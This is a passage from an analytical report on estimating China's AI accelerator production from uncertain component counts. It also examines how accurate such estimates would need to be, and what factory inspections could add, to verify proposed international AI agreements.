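Huawei is also bringing more of the work in-house. Patel and colleagues described a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates, partly through shell companies, and reported that the factories' combined output could eventually exceed SMIC's. When a company makes its own dies, no supplier records a sale, so the method used for American designers would lose the seller's data too.

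Listed Chinese designers disclose more. Cambricon's annual report lists 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold in 2025. Epoch AI used the revenue of each business segment to remove about 7,000 small chips for other devices, leaving 110,000 data-centre accelerators. Revenue alone can give the wrong count. Cambricon's average price per accelerator rose by 26% in a year, so dividing its 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have given about 139,000. Huawei made roughly seven times as many accelerators as Cambricon sold that year, and it has no outside shareholders who could demand similar figures.

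## A worked calculation: how far three uncertain counts narrow the estimate

Each of the three component counts for Huawei is uncertain by a factor of three or more. Combining them can give a fairly good estimate, or one hardly better than the best single count, depending on how the counts relate to each other. The illustrative example here covers one year's production of an accelerator like the Ascend 910C, with ranges based on the disputed figures for SMIC, CXMT and SJ Semiconductor. It does not estimate Huawei's output in any real year.

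### Three counts from five uncertain inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers for the Ascend, per month | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4.0 |
| Die yield | 18% | 28.5% | 45% | 2.5 |
| HBM stacks per year | 2 million | 3.74 million | 7 million | 3.5 |
| Packaging wafers per month | 2,000 | 3,460 | 6,000 | 3.0 |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 79.4% | 90% | 1.29 |

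The low and high values bound a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The middle value is their geometric mean. For logic wafers, the middle value of 10,000 is twice the low value and half the high one.

A logic wafer holds 80 dies and a packaging wafer is enough for 17 accelerators. Each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks. The middle values then give three counts, calculated here from unrounded inputs:

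- logic: 10,000 × 12 × 80 × 28.5% ÷ 2 × 79.4% = 1.08 million accelerators
- memory: 3.74 million ÷ 8 × 79.4% = 371,000
- packaging: 3,460 × 12 × 17 × 79.4% = 561,000

### How the errors combine

If the errors are independent, setting all the inputs to their low values and then all to their high values gives far too wide a 90% range for the logic count. The result is 302,000 to 3.9 million, a factor of 12.9, but the chance that all three uncertain inputs are below their low values is only one in 8,000.

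Logarithms give a better answer because they turn multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent errors add. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the high ÷ low ratios of the inputs, the ratio R of the result follows from

ln R = √((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)²)

The rule is exact if the logarithm of each input follows a normal distribution. For the logic count, the logarithms are 1.386 for the wafers, 0.916 for the die yield and 0.251 for the packaging yield. Their squares add up to 2.82, the square root is 1.68, and e^1.68 is 5.4. The memory count has only two uncertain inputs, with logarithms of 1.253 and 0.251. They combine in the same way to 1.28, or a factor of 3.6.

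| Count | Middle | 90% range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1.08 million | 470,000–2.5 million | 5.4 |
| Memory | 371,000 | 196,000–703,000 | 3.6 |
| Packaging | 561,000 | 319,000–985,000 | 3.1 |

Because the rule squares each term, the largest error dominates. Learning the exact packaging yield would narrow the uncertainty in the logic count only from a factor of 5.4 to 5.3, while learning the exact number of wafers would narrow it to 2.6. The uncertainty in dies per wafer is too small to make a visible difference.

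The errors may not be independent, however. An optimistic source might overstate both SMIC's wafer count and its yield. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two errors, the logic count's range grows to a factor of 7.6. The errors can also offset each other. If an analyst works out the wafer count from a known number of dies and assumes too low a yield, the wafer count will be too high, but the product of the two stays about right. With a correlation of −0.5, the factor falls to 3.5.

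### When all three counts measure the same output

Suppose the designer uses every die, every stack and every packaging slot, and holds no stocks at the start or end of the year. The three counts are then three measurements of the same number. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, describes the standard way to combine such measurements, the best linear unbiased estimate. It is a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise measurements. For independent errors, each weight is proportional to one over the square of the uncertainty. If W is the logarithm of the combined high ÷ low ratio,

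1 ÷ W² = 1 ÷ 1.68² + 1 ÷ 1.28² + 1 ÷ 1.13²

The combined estimate is 555,000 accelerators, with weights of 20% for logic, 35% for memory and 45% for packaging. The range is 380,000 to 810,000, so the top is 2.1 times the bottom. W, the natural log of that ratio, is 0.755.

This is a large improvement on the factor of 3.1 for packaging alone, but most of the improvement comes from the two better counts. Without the logic count, the factor would be 2.3.

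The averaging uses logarithms to avoid a bias. Lista warns that when the stated uncertainty depends on the measured value, measurements that happen to be low get too much weight. If two counts of 300,000 and 600,000 are each uncertain by 30%, the lower count has half the absolute error, so it gets four times the weight, and the average is 360,000. On a logarithmic scale, both counts get the same weight, and the average is 424,000.

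### Errors that the counts share

The calculation above treats the three counts as independent, but all three use the same packaging yield, and averaging them can't reduce an error in it. Lista's formula for this case averages only the separate errors, then adds the shared error in full. This raises the combined factor from 2.13 to 2.18.

The effect is small because the packaging yield has a narrow range in this example. If the yield could be anywhere from 50% to 97%, the correct factor would be 2.7, and an analyst who ignored the sharing would report 2.3. Better measurements of everything else could never make the estimate's range narrower than the range of the packaging yield.

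Analysts who copy each other cause a bigger problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit tends to be "remarkably low". For J equally reliable analysts whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent analysts is

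n = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

If five forecasts of the HBM supply each had a range of a factor of 3.5 and were independent, their average would have a range of a factor of 1.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the five are equivalent to only 1.2 independent forecasts, and their average still has a range of 3.2. A thousand such forecasts would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* discusses this result and concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

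Chip forecasts spread in this way. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* repeats SemiAnalysis's figures for SMIC's capacity alongside a much lower JP Morgan forecast of Huawei's die supply. A reader who averaged SemiAnalysis, Tom's Hardware and JP Morgan would count SemiAnalysis twice. The JP Morgan forecast for 2025 implies about 250,000 accelerators, far below the logic range in this example, and an average dominated by copies would hide that disagreement.

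When an analyst suspects copying between forecasts but can't measure it, assuming a very high correlation can understate the uncertainty. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) explains why. Suppose one memory forecast is uncertain by a factor of 2, and another, partly copied from it, by a factor of 4. If their errors are independent, the combined factor is 1.9. At a correlation of 0.5, the poorer forecast gets no weight and the factor is 2.0. At 0.9, the poorer forecast gets a negative weight and the factor falls to 1.7.

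The formula in effect uses the gap between the two forecasts to estimate their common error. This is valid only if the analyst knows the correlation accurately. Nobody does for forecasts of Chinese chip production, so it is safer to leave out the forecast that copies the other.

All of these results also depend on the input ranges being wide enough. If the analyst is overconfident and the true ranges are one and a half times as wide on the logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 3.2 instead of 2.2.

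### When logic has slack

The assumption that the designer uses every component is unrealistic for Huawei, which most analysts believe has more logic dies than it has memory for. If some components may be left over, each count gives an upper limit on output rather than an estimate of it, and output is the lowest of the three limits.

In this example, the middle logic count is 2.9 times the middle memory count. In random draws from the input ranges, the memory count is lower than the logic count about 95% of the time, so the logic count rarely affects the result. Including it lowers the top of the memory-based range from 703,000 to about 680,000 and leaves the bottom unchanged.

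The packaging count narrows the estimate more, because packaging is lower than memory in about a fifth of the draws. With all three ceilings, the median output is 353,000 and the range is 195,000 to 590,000. The top of that range is 3.0 times the bottom, compared with 3.6 times for memory alone and 2.2 times for three counts of the same output.

Averaging the counts when one input is in surplus gives a wrong answer that looks precise. The weighted average of 555,000 is 57% above the middle value of 353,000, which is outside the range the analyst would report. The surplus logic dies raise the average although nobody can turn them into accelerators.

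The logic count will become more useful if China's memory supply grows faster than its logic supply. If the number of HBM stacks tripled and nothing else changed, logic and memory would be about equally likely to be the lower count. SemiAnalysis, whose forecast Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT's HBM wafers to rise from 30,000 per month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI also notes that Huawei could pair more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, which would require more logic per accelerator and could make SMIC's wafers the bottleneck.

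### When the opening stock is unknown

Now suppose the designer starts the year with between 500,000 and 5 million HBM stacks in storage, roughly the range of uncertainty about what Huawei had left at the start of 2026. If it used the whole stock, the middle estimate of its memory supply would rise from 3.7 million to 5.7 million stacks. Memory and packaging would then be about equally likely to run out first, and output would be between 280,000 and 720,000 accelerators.

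If the designer saved the whole stock for the following year, the range would still be 195,000 to 590,000. An analyst who can't rule out either choice needs a range of 195,000 to 720,000, a factor of 3.7. The three counts together then give a range no tighter than the memory count alone gave when there were no stocks.

| Situation | Middle | 90% range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory count alone, no stocks | 371,000 | 196,000–703,000 | 3.6 |
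| Three counts, nothing left over | 555,000 | 375,000–820,000 | 2.2 |
| Three counts, slack possible | 353,000 | 195,000–590,000 | 3.0 |
| Three counts, slack possible, unknown memory stock | 353,000–457,000 | 195,000–720,000 | 3.7 |

To remove this extra uncertainty, the analyst would have to know the stock at both the start and the end of the year.

### Data reconciliation

Chemical engineers have a method for this kind of problem. The meters in a plant never agree perfectly, so the measured flow into a tank rarely equals the measured flow out. Data reconciliation adjusts the measurements until they obey the balance, changing the least reliable ones most. Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, trace it to the early 1950s, and several textbooks now cover it. For independent errors, the method finds the values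 that satisfy every balance and minimise

sum of (adjustment ÷ standard error)²

Reconciliation requires the user to supply the balances and the size of each measurement's error. Narasimhan and Bhatt tested it on a simulated network with six flows and four balances, where they knew the true values. Over 1,000 samples, it reduced the typical error of every flow. The error of the worst-measured flow fell most, from 6.5 to 2.5.

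Combining the three counts for a year with no slack or stocks is a small case of the same method. In such a year the balances require the counts to be equal, and on a logarithmic scale the method can also divide the adjustments among the inputs.

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers per month | 10,000 | 6,300 |
| Die yield | 28.5% | 23% |
| HBM stacks | 3.7 million | 5.6 million |
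| Packaging wafers per month | 3,460 | 3,420 |
| Packaging yield | 79.4% | 79.4% |

All three counts now come to about 555,000. Reconciling them lowers the estimated number of wafers more than the estimated die yield because the wafer figure was less certain. It can't improve the estimate of packaging yield, which all three counts share.

The adjusted figures are only as reliable as the balances. If the designer really had surplus dies, the method would have raised the estimate of memory supply by half to remove a real mismatch. A forecast for the next year based on the 5.6 million stacks would then carry the same error.

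#### What an unmeasured flow does

Narasimhan and Bhatt repeated their test with meters on only three of the six flows. The estimates for two of the measured flows still improved, though less than before. The third did not improve, because every balance that included it also included an unmeasured flow, so an error in its measurement could not be distinguished from a change in the unmeasured flow.

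Stocks have the same effect on component counts. If unknown amounts of dies and memory can go into or out of storage, production of either no longer has to match output. Packaging capacity can't be stored, so in a year with no slack the estimate would rest on the packaging count alone, with its factor of 3.1. If the designer were known to have used between half and twice as many dies as the factories made that year, and the same for memory, the factor would fall to 2.5.

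#### Testing for gross errors

Reconciliation assumes errors are random and centred on zero. A wrong assumption in the inputs, such as a yield that includes salvaged dies when the formula excludes them, instead pushes the result in one direction. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) explains that such errors bias the reconciled values too, so engineers try to detect and remove them before relying on the result.

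*Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) reviews the tests for these gross errors. The simplest sums the squared mismatches in the balances, scaled by their expected size and adjusted for correlation. If the errors are only random, the total follows a chi-squared distribution, so an unusually large total suggests that something else is wrong.

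One of their examples is a process unit with two flows in and two out, carrying three chemicals in known proportions. The total was 8.5, just above 7.8, the threshold that random errors would exceed 5% of the time. To find the faulty measurement, they left out one at a time. Leaving out the second or third reduced the total to 1.0 or 1.6 respectively, so they suspected those two.

They could do this only because they had a separate balance for each chemical. With a single balance for total mass, all four measurements get the same test score, 0.625, so the test can't identify which one is wrong. That score is also too low to indicate any error at all.

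The chi-squared total for the three accelerator counts is 2.9, below the threshold of 6.0 for two balances, so the counts pass even though the logic count is nearly three times the memory count. With ranges this wide, a test comparing only those two counts would find a significant difference at the 5% level only if they differed by a factor of about 3.5. An analyst could therefore assume that nothing is left over, get a combined range of 2.2, check the counts against each other and find no sign that the assumption is false.

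If all the ranges were half as wide on the logarithmic scale, the test would flag differences as small as 1.9-fold. Better measurements would therefore improve the test as well as the estimate.

### Which measurement would narrow the estimate most

The table compares the inputs by showing the high ÷ low ratio for output, assuming no stocks, if an analyst halves the width of one input's range on a logarithmic scale. For HBM stacks, this means narrowing the range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 1.9.

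| Improved input | Nothing left over | Slack possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Logic wafers | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Die yield | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| HBM stacks | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Packaging wafers | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Packaging yield | 2.1 | 3.0 |

A better memory count is the best choice unless the analyst is sure that nothing is left over. It is the only one of the five that helps much when something is left over, and it is almost as useful as a better packaging count when nothing is. While memory is scarce, better figures for SMIC's wafers and yield would hardly change the estimate of output, but they would help an analyst estimate how many dies Huawei is saving for later.

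If the memory stock is unknown, finding out how much of it the designer used also helps. Learning that the designer had used the whole stock could narrow the range from a factor of 3.7 to 2.6, and learning that it had used none could narrow it to 3.0.

This ranking can change within a year or two. According to TrendForce, CXMT plans to expand its HBM3E output significantly in 2027. If that gives Huawei ample memory, measuring packaging or logic will be most useful.

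### Finding a wrong assumption

A second count can tighten an estimate only if both counts measure the same thing and their errors are largely independent and similar in size. It can also show that an assumption is wrong, even if it is very rough, provided the gap between the counts is larger than any plausible error.

CXMT's revenue implies that it could have sold enough HBM for at most 36,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, while IDC counted 812,000 Huawei accelerator cards shipped in China that year. No plausible error in yield or price explains a gap of more than twentyfold. The gap therefore rules out the assumption that Huawei used only Chinese HBM, even if neither number is known to within a factor of two.

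A supply of dies far above output may only mean slack. But output can't exceed the supply of any necessary component, so if the figures appear to show that it does, one of them is wrong or the analyst has missed a source. Even consistent figures can be wrong. Epoch AI cautions that a residual of zero in its American data doesn't necessarily mean the four designers used the whole supply, since timing errors could also raise estimated use that far.

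Multiplying out a forecast's own figures can show that they are inconsistent. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, wrote that if SMIC gave half its output to Ascend chips, Huawei would get over 5 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter of 2026, even at a yield below 50%. Half of the 60,000 wafers per month forecast for that year comes to 90,000 wafers per quarter. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 7.2 million dies, of which fewer than 3.6 million would work at that yield. Reaching 5 million would take a yield of about 69%.

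The capacity, the share, the yield or the period could be wrong. Finding out which takes evidence other than the arithmetic, such as the teardowns that revealed foreign memory in the 910C.

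## What accuracy proposed AI agreements would need from production counts

How accurate a production estimate must be depends on how many accelerators a country could hide without defeating an international agreement's purpose. An estimate whose range spans a factor of two or three may be good enough for one agreement and useless for another. One proposal would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites, while another describes a scenario that goes well despite a covert project with about 500,000.

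### How much hidden computing power each proposal tolerates

The strictest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100e (20 Ascend 910Cs or 31 Ascend 950s) outside monitored facilities.

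The limit on chips is consistent with the limits on training. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same speed, a stock of 88,000 H100e, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, would reach 10²⁴ in just over three hours.

The 16 H100e apply to each location, so they aren't a tolerance for the national total. For new chips, the draft aims for no losses. It would require tracking them from production onward so that none leave the monitored system, and would extend monitoring to testing, server assembly and key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of logic dies, HBM stacks and packages.

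*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement called Plan A, which their organisation, the AI Futures Project, presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of the 200 million is used for AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much computing power as the legal researchers.

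The AI Futures Project expects such a small project to fall behind, and puts the chance that it would both stay hidden and progress fast enough at less than 10%. Plan A also lets legal computing power keep growing, so a fixed hidden stock matters less each year. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues freezes the permitted scale of training, so the same hidden stock would give a violator a much larger advantage than under Plan A.

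Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post explaining the scheme, reports Plan A's best-known accuracy figure, an estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This predicts how well a search of data centres and sales records would go, and doesn't set a standard for factory monitoring. The missing 1.5% of 200 million H100e would be 3 million. Plan A also estimates how much computing power a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the deal and avoided giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, so the 500,000 in the scenario is toward the low end.

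Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and asked how small a hidden facility must be before it becomes too hard to find. They concluded that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, because buildings of that size rarely have such large cooling equipment. At 1 megawatt, the coolers look like those on a hospital or supermarket.

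The detection limit of 10,000 H100e rests on a single study of satellite images. Its classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The real limit could therefore be well below 10,000 H100e. Deliberate concealment would raise it, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

Two of the eight proposals compared also set strict limits on computing speed. Miotti and colleagues set theirs at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre set his at 10²⁰. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, these limits equal about 5,000 and 50,000 H100e.

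The table compares these amounts with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei in 2026. Suppose Huawei declares this total and an outside estimate agrees with it. To be 95% sure that Huawei has left out no more than a given amount, an analyst needs the top of the estimate's 90% range to be no more than that amount above the declared total.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Where the figure comes from | Share of Huawei's output | Widest usable range (high ÷ low) |
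|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Site limit, Scher and colleagues | 0.002% | 1.00004 |
| 5,000 | Speed limit, Miotti and colleagues | 0.6% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | Satellite detection, Koopmanschap and Barten | 1.1% | 1.02 |
| 50,000 | Speed limit, Aguirre | 5.7% | 1.12 |
| 100,000 | Largest concealed site not ruled out, Koopmanschap and Barten | 11% | 1.24 |
| 500,000 | Covert project, Kokotajlo and colleagues | 57% | 2.5 |

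### What a remote estimate can check

A 10% error in the Huawei total is 88,000 H100e, almost nine times the smallest amount satellites can reliably detect at one site. A cheat could split that many among nine or ten buildings, each just small enough to escape notice.

Actual errors are likely to be larger. In the worked example, the high estimate from three counts was 2.2 times the low one when no components were left over, and 3.0 times when some might be. Centred on 880,000 H100e, those ranges run from 590,000 to 1.3 million and from 510,000 to 1.5 million. The first would be just narrow enough to rule out a hidden stock of 500,000. But Plan A's deal comes in 2029, when Chinese output will probably be much higher. If China made 5 million H100e a year, a hidden stock of 500,000 would be a tenth of the total, and ruling it out would require a high estimate no more than 1.2 times the low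 one.

China would have the same difficulty checking the United States. Epoch AI's median for Nvidia in 2026 is 23 million H100e, so a 10% error would be 2.3 million, more than four times the covert project in Plan A. Audited accounts make the percentage error smaller for the United States than for China, but the missing stock could still be larger.

Remote estimates work better for a coarse cap on national output. With a range of 3.0, an estimate of 880,000 H100e shows with 95% confidence that output was below about 1.5 million. That would verify compliance with a cap of 2 million, but not with a cap of 1 million. A country could exceed its declaration by 100,000 without anyone noticing, which may be acceptable if the parties only want to keep their totals roughly balanced. The parties would not need to know where any particular accelerator was.

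Ruling out a small missing stock is much harder, because making one takes so little production. About 20,000 Ascend 950s provide 10,000 H100e. With 51 working dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would need 970 logic wafers to make them, or 16 hours of SMIC's output at 45,000 wafers per month. If they were 950PRs, they would probably contain no HBM, so even a perfect HBM count would miss them.

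Koopmanschap and Barten use a production total to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expected further work to trace many of the other 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound. But the 20.2 million is also an estimate, and if it were 5% too low, the calculation would miss about another million chips.

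### Whether production is concentrated enough to monitor

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think it is feasible to monitor new production. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging, three companies make HBM, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines. Governments could follow every chip from these few suppliers to a monitored data centre. If that failed, they could halt production.

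That list leaves out most of the companies that a count of Chinese accelerators depends on, including SMIC, CXMT, SJ Semiconductor and any factories Huawei runs itself. Tracking extreme ultraviolet machines would not limit SMIC's output, because SMIC makes its chips without them. An agreement that monitored only TSMC and the three established memory makers would cover nearly all American accelerators but few of the new Chinese ones.

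The Chinese factories are also few and large. A factory for advanced logic takes years to build and needs hundreds of specialised machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret one that can make frontier AI chips, and they propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. Astral Codex Ten points out that all the relevant companies are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. The two governments could order the factories to supply only licensed customers, and both could take part in the audits.

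This resolves the concern about finding the factories, provided that China takes part. Inspectors would still have to measure what the factories produce. SMIC makes phone chips on the same lines as Ascend dies, so an inspector who sees a line running learns little about how many accelerators it supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include some form of production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

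Packaging is the easiest of the three stages to hide. Making Ascend 950DTs equivalent to 10,000 H100s in a year would take about 770 packaging wafers, or 65 per month. That is less than 2% of the 3,700 per month estimated from SJ Semiconductor's revenue. A line that small might fit in an ordinary industrial building. But it would still need logic dies and HBM stacks from large factories, so inspectors would do better to count those parts where they are made than to search for every packaging line.

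### From estimates to records

Manufacturers track their own production closely, so inspectors inside a factory would not have to infer the Ascend's yield from a phone chip's or guess what share of SMIC's wafers goes to the Ascend. An agreement could require manufacturers to declare the following records.

| Record | What it shows | How a cheat could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer log | How many wafers the factory started for each product | Omit some wafers |
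| Die test map | Which dies on each wafer passed | Mark good dies as rejects |
| HBM stack serial numbers | Where each working stack went | List good stacks as failures |
| Package serial numbers | Which dies and stacks each accelerator contains | List working accelerators as failures |
| Witnessed scrap | Which parts the factory destroyed in front of inspectors | Substitute worthless parts |

With these records, an inspector can draw up a balance for the dies:

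dies printed = dies in working accelerators + dies in storage + dies scrapped

The number of dies printed is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of dies in the printing pattern, which is known exactly. Yield no longer appears in the calculation, because every die must be accounted for, whether or not it works. Nuclear inspectors keep similar balances for uranium and plutonium, but they have to measure bulk material, whereas dies can be counted.

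Inspection needs little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately if inspectors had access, and the same should be true of chip factories. Getting access would be harder, because test maps would reveal yields, which chipmakers guard closely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information.

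A factory could limit the leak by giving inspectors a digital fingerprint of each test map on the day of the test. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the map, but any later change to the map would produce a different fingerprint. Inspectors could then ask for a few maps chosen at random and confirm that nobody had altered them.

### How a false yield could hide good dies

A factory could divert working dies by reporting that they failed. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 implies about 4,400 wafers per month for the Ascend 950, or 52,800 per year, with 143 dies on each. Suppose that 58 dies per wafer work but the factory declares 51. For the same phone-chip yield, the negative binomial formula gives 58 and the Poisson formula gives 51, so an outsider could not dismiss either number.

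The factory would keep seven good dies per wafer, or 370,000 a year. At an 80% packaging yield, that is enough for 148,000 accelerators, or 75,000 H100e. To hide 10,000 H100e, the factory would have to divert less than one die per wafer and understate its yield by only two-thirds of a percentage point.

New processes leave more room for this than mature ones, because nobody knows what their yield should be. If the 20% to 30% yield reported for CXMT's HBM3E refers to finished stacks, the difference between 20% and 30% amounts to about 100,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, or 50,000 H100e. A memory maker with a long record of 90% yields would find it harder to explain a drop to 80%.

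Diverted dies are useless until someone packages them with memory. To make 148,000 extra 950DTs, the cheat would also need 5,800 packaging wafers and 740,000 HBM stacks, about half of the 1.5 million stacks that CXMT could make for 2026 on Epoch AI's method. CXMT would have to declare roughly half its real yield, and the packaging company would have to leave thousands of wafers out of its log. The die, memory and packaging records would need to be wrong by matching amounts every month, at companies with different staff and suppliers. If any one set were accurate, it would show that parts were missing or that a packaging line was busier than declared.

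The check is weaker for the 950PR because there are probably no HBM records to falsify and because inspectors could not expect to notice its memory in the ordinary DRAM market.

Falsifying the packaging yield takes even less coordination. If an assembler declares that 80% of packages work when 90% do, it records a tenth of all the packages it starts as failures when they are working accelerators. The die and memory factories can report truthfully, since every part they shipped did go into a package. If the assembler declared 1.07 million Ascend 950s, it would have another 134,000 undeclared, or 68,000 H100e.

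Failed packages are therefore the scrap most worth watching. In this example, inspectors would expect to see the assembler destroy 267,000 of them, but only half that many would exist. The assembler could make up the difference with dummies built from reject dies and faulty stacks. To detect the dummies, inspectors would have to open some packages and compare the parts inside with the test maps. The dummies would also use up 267,000 reject dies, which would be missing from the logic factory's scrap.

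### What random checks add

Inspectors don't have to examine every die. They can pick positions on the test maps at random and ask the factory to produce the dies that it says failed there. If a share f of the declared rejects is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one missing die is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the Ascend 950 example, the factory declares 92 rejects per wafer, or 4.9 million per year.

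| Hidden in a year (H100e) | Good dies diverted per wafer | Share of declared rejects | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 7 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 1.0% | 293 |
| 16 | 0.0015 | 0.0016% | about 180,000 |

A few hundred checks a year could detect a diversion far too small for any remote estimate to reveal. Detecting a diversion of 16 H100e would require checking nearly 4% of all rejects, which is more than people could examine by hand, though cameras on the scrap line might be able to do it.

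These numbers are correct only if an honest factory never loses a die, but some dies break during sawing or handling. If 0.5% of rejects normally go missing, inspectors would need about 1,000 checks to distinguish that from a 1.5% loss while keeping the risks of a false alarm and of a missed diversion at 5% each. A factory could also replace the missing dies with rejects from undeclared wafers, so inspectors would need to check the wafer log separately, for instance against purchases of blank wafers.

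Watching the tests is a less sensitive method. Suppose the number of working dies typically varies by 10 from wafer to wafer. If inspectors observe the testing of 100 random wafers, they can estimate the average to within about 1.6 dies, with 90% confidence. They could then detect a factory hiding seven dies per wafer, but not one hiding 0.94. Checking where the rejects went avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on the expected yield.

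### Chips outside the factory records

New records cannot cover components made before the records begin. Huawei ended 2025 with between 400,000 and almost 3 million unpackaged Ascend dies, depending on how many SMIC had made. With enough memory, 3 million 910C dies would provide 950,000 H100e of compute, almost twice as much as the covert project in Plan A.

Loose dies could easily escape a system designed to find finished chips. They draw no power and need no cooling, and the silicon in 3 million of them would fill less than two cubic metres. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into tracking new chips and locating existing ones, mainly by looking for the data centres that house them. A die in a warehouse is neither a new wafer nor part of a data centre, so the parties would have to declare their stocks of dies and HBM stacks when the agreement began. Inspectors could count the declared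 stocks, but for undeclared dies they would have only remote estimates of past production.

Accelerators can also go missing after a factory has counted them accurately. Epoch AI found evidence that smugglers had brought nearly 300,000 H100e of Nvidia accelerators into China by the end of 2025, equal to about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained legally or produced itself. Those accelerators came from the best-documented supply chain in the industry, and Nvidia would have recorded their sale. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore propose that inspectors follow each new accelerator until someone installs it in a monitored facility.
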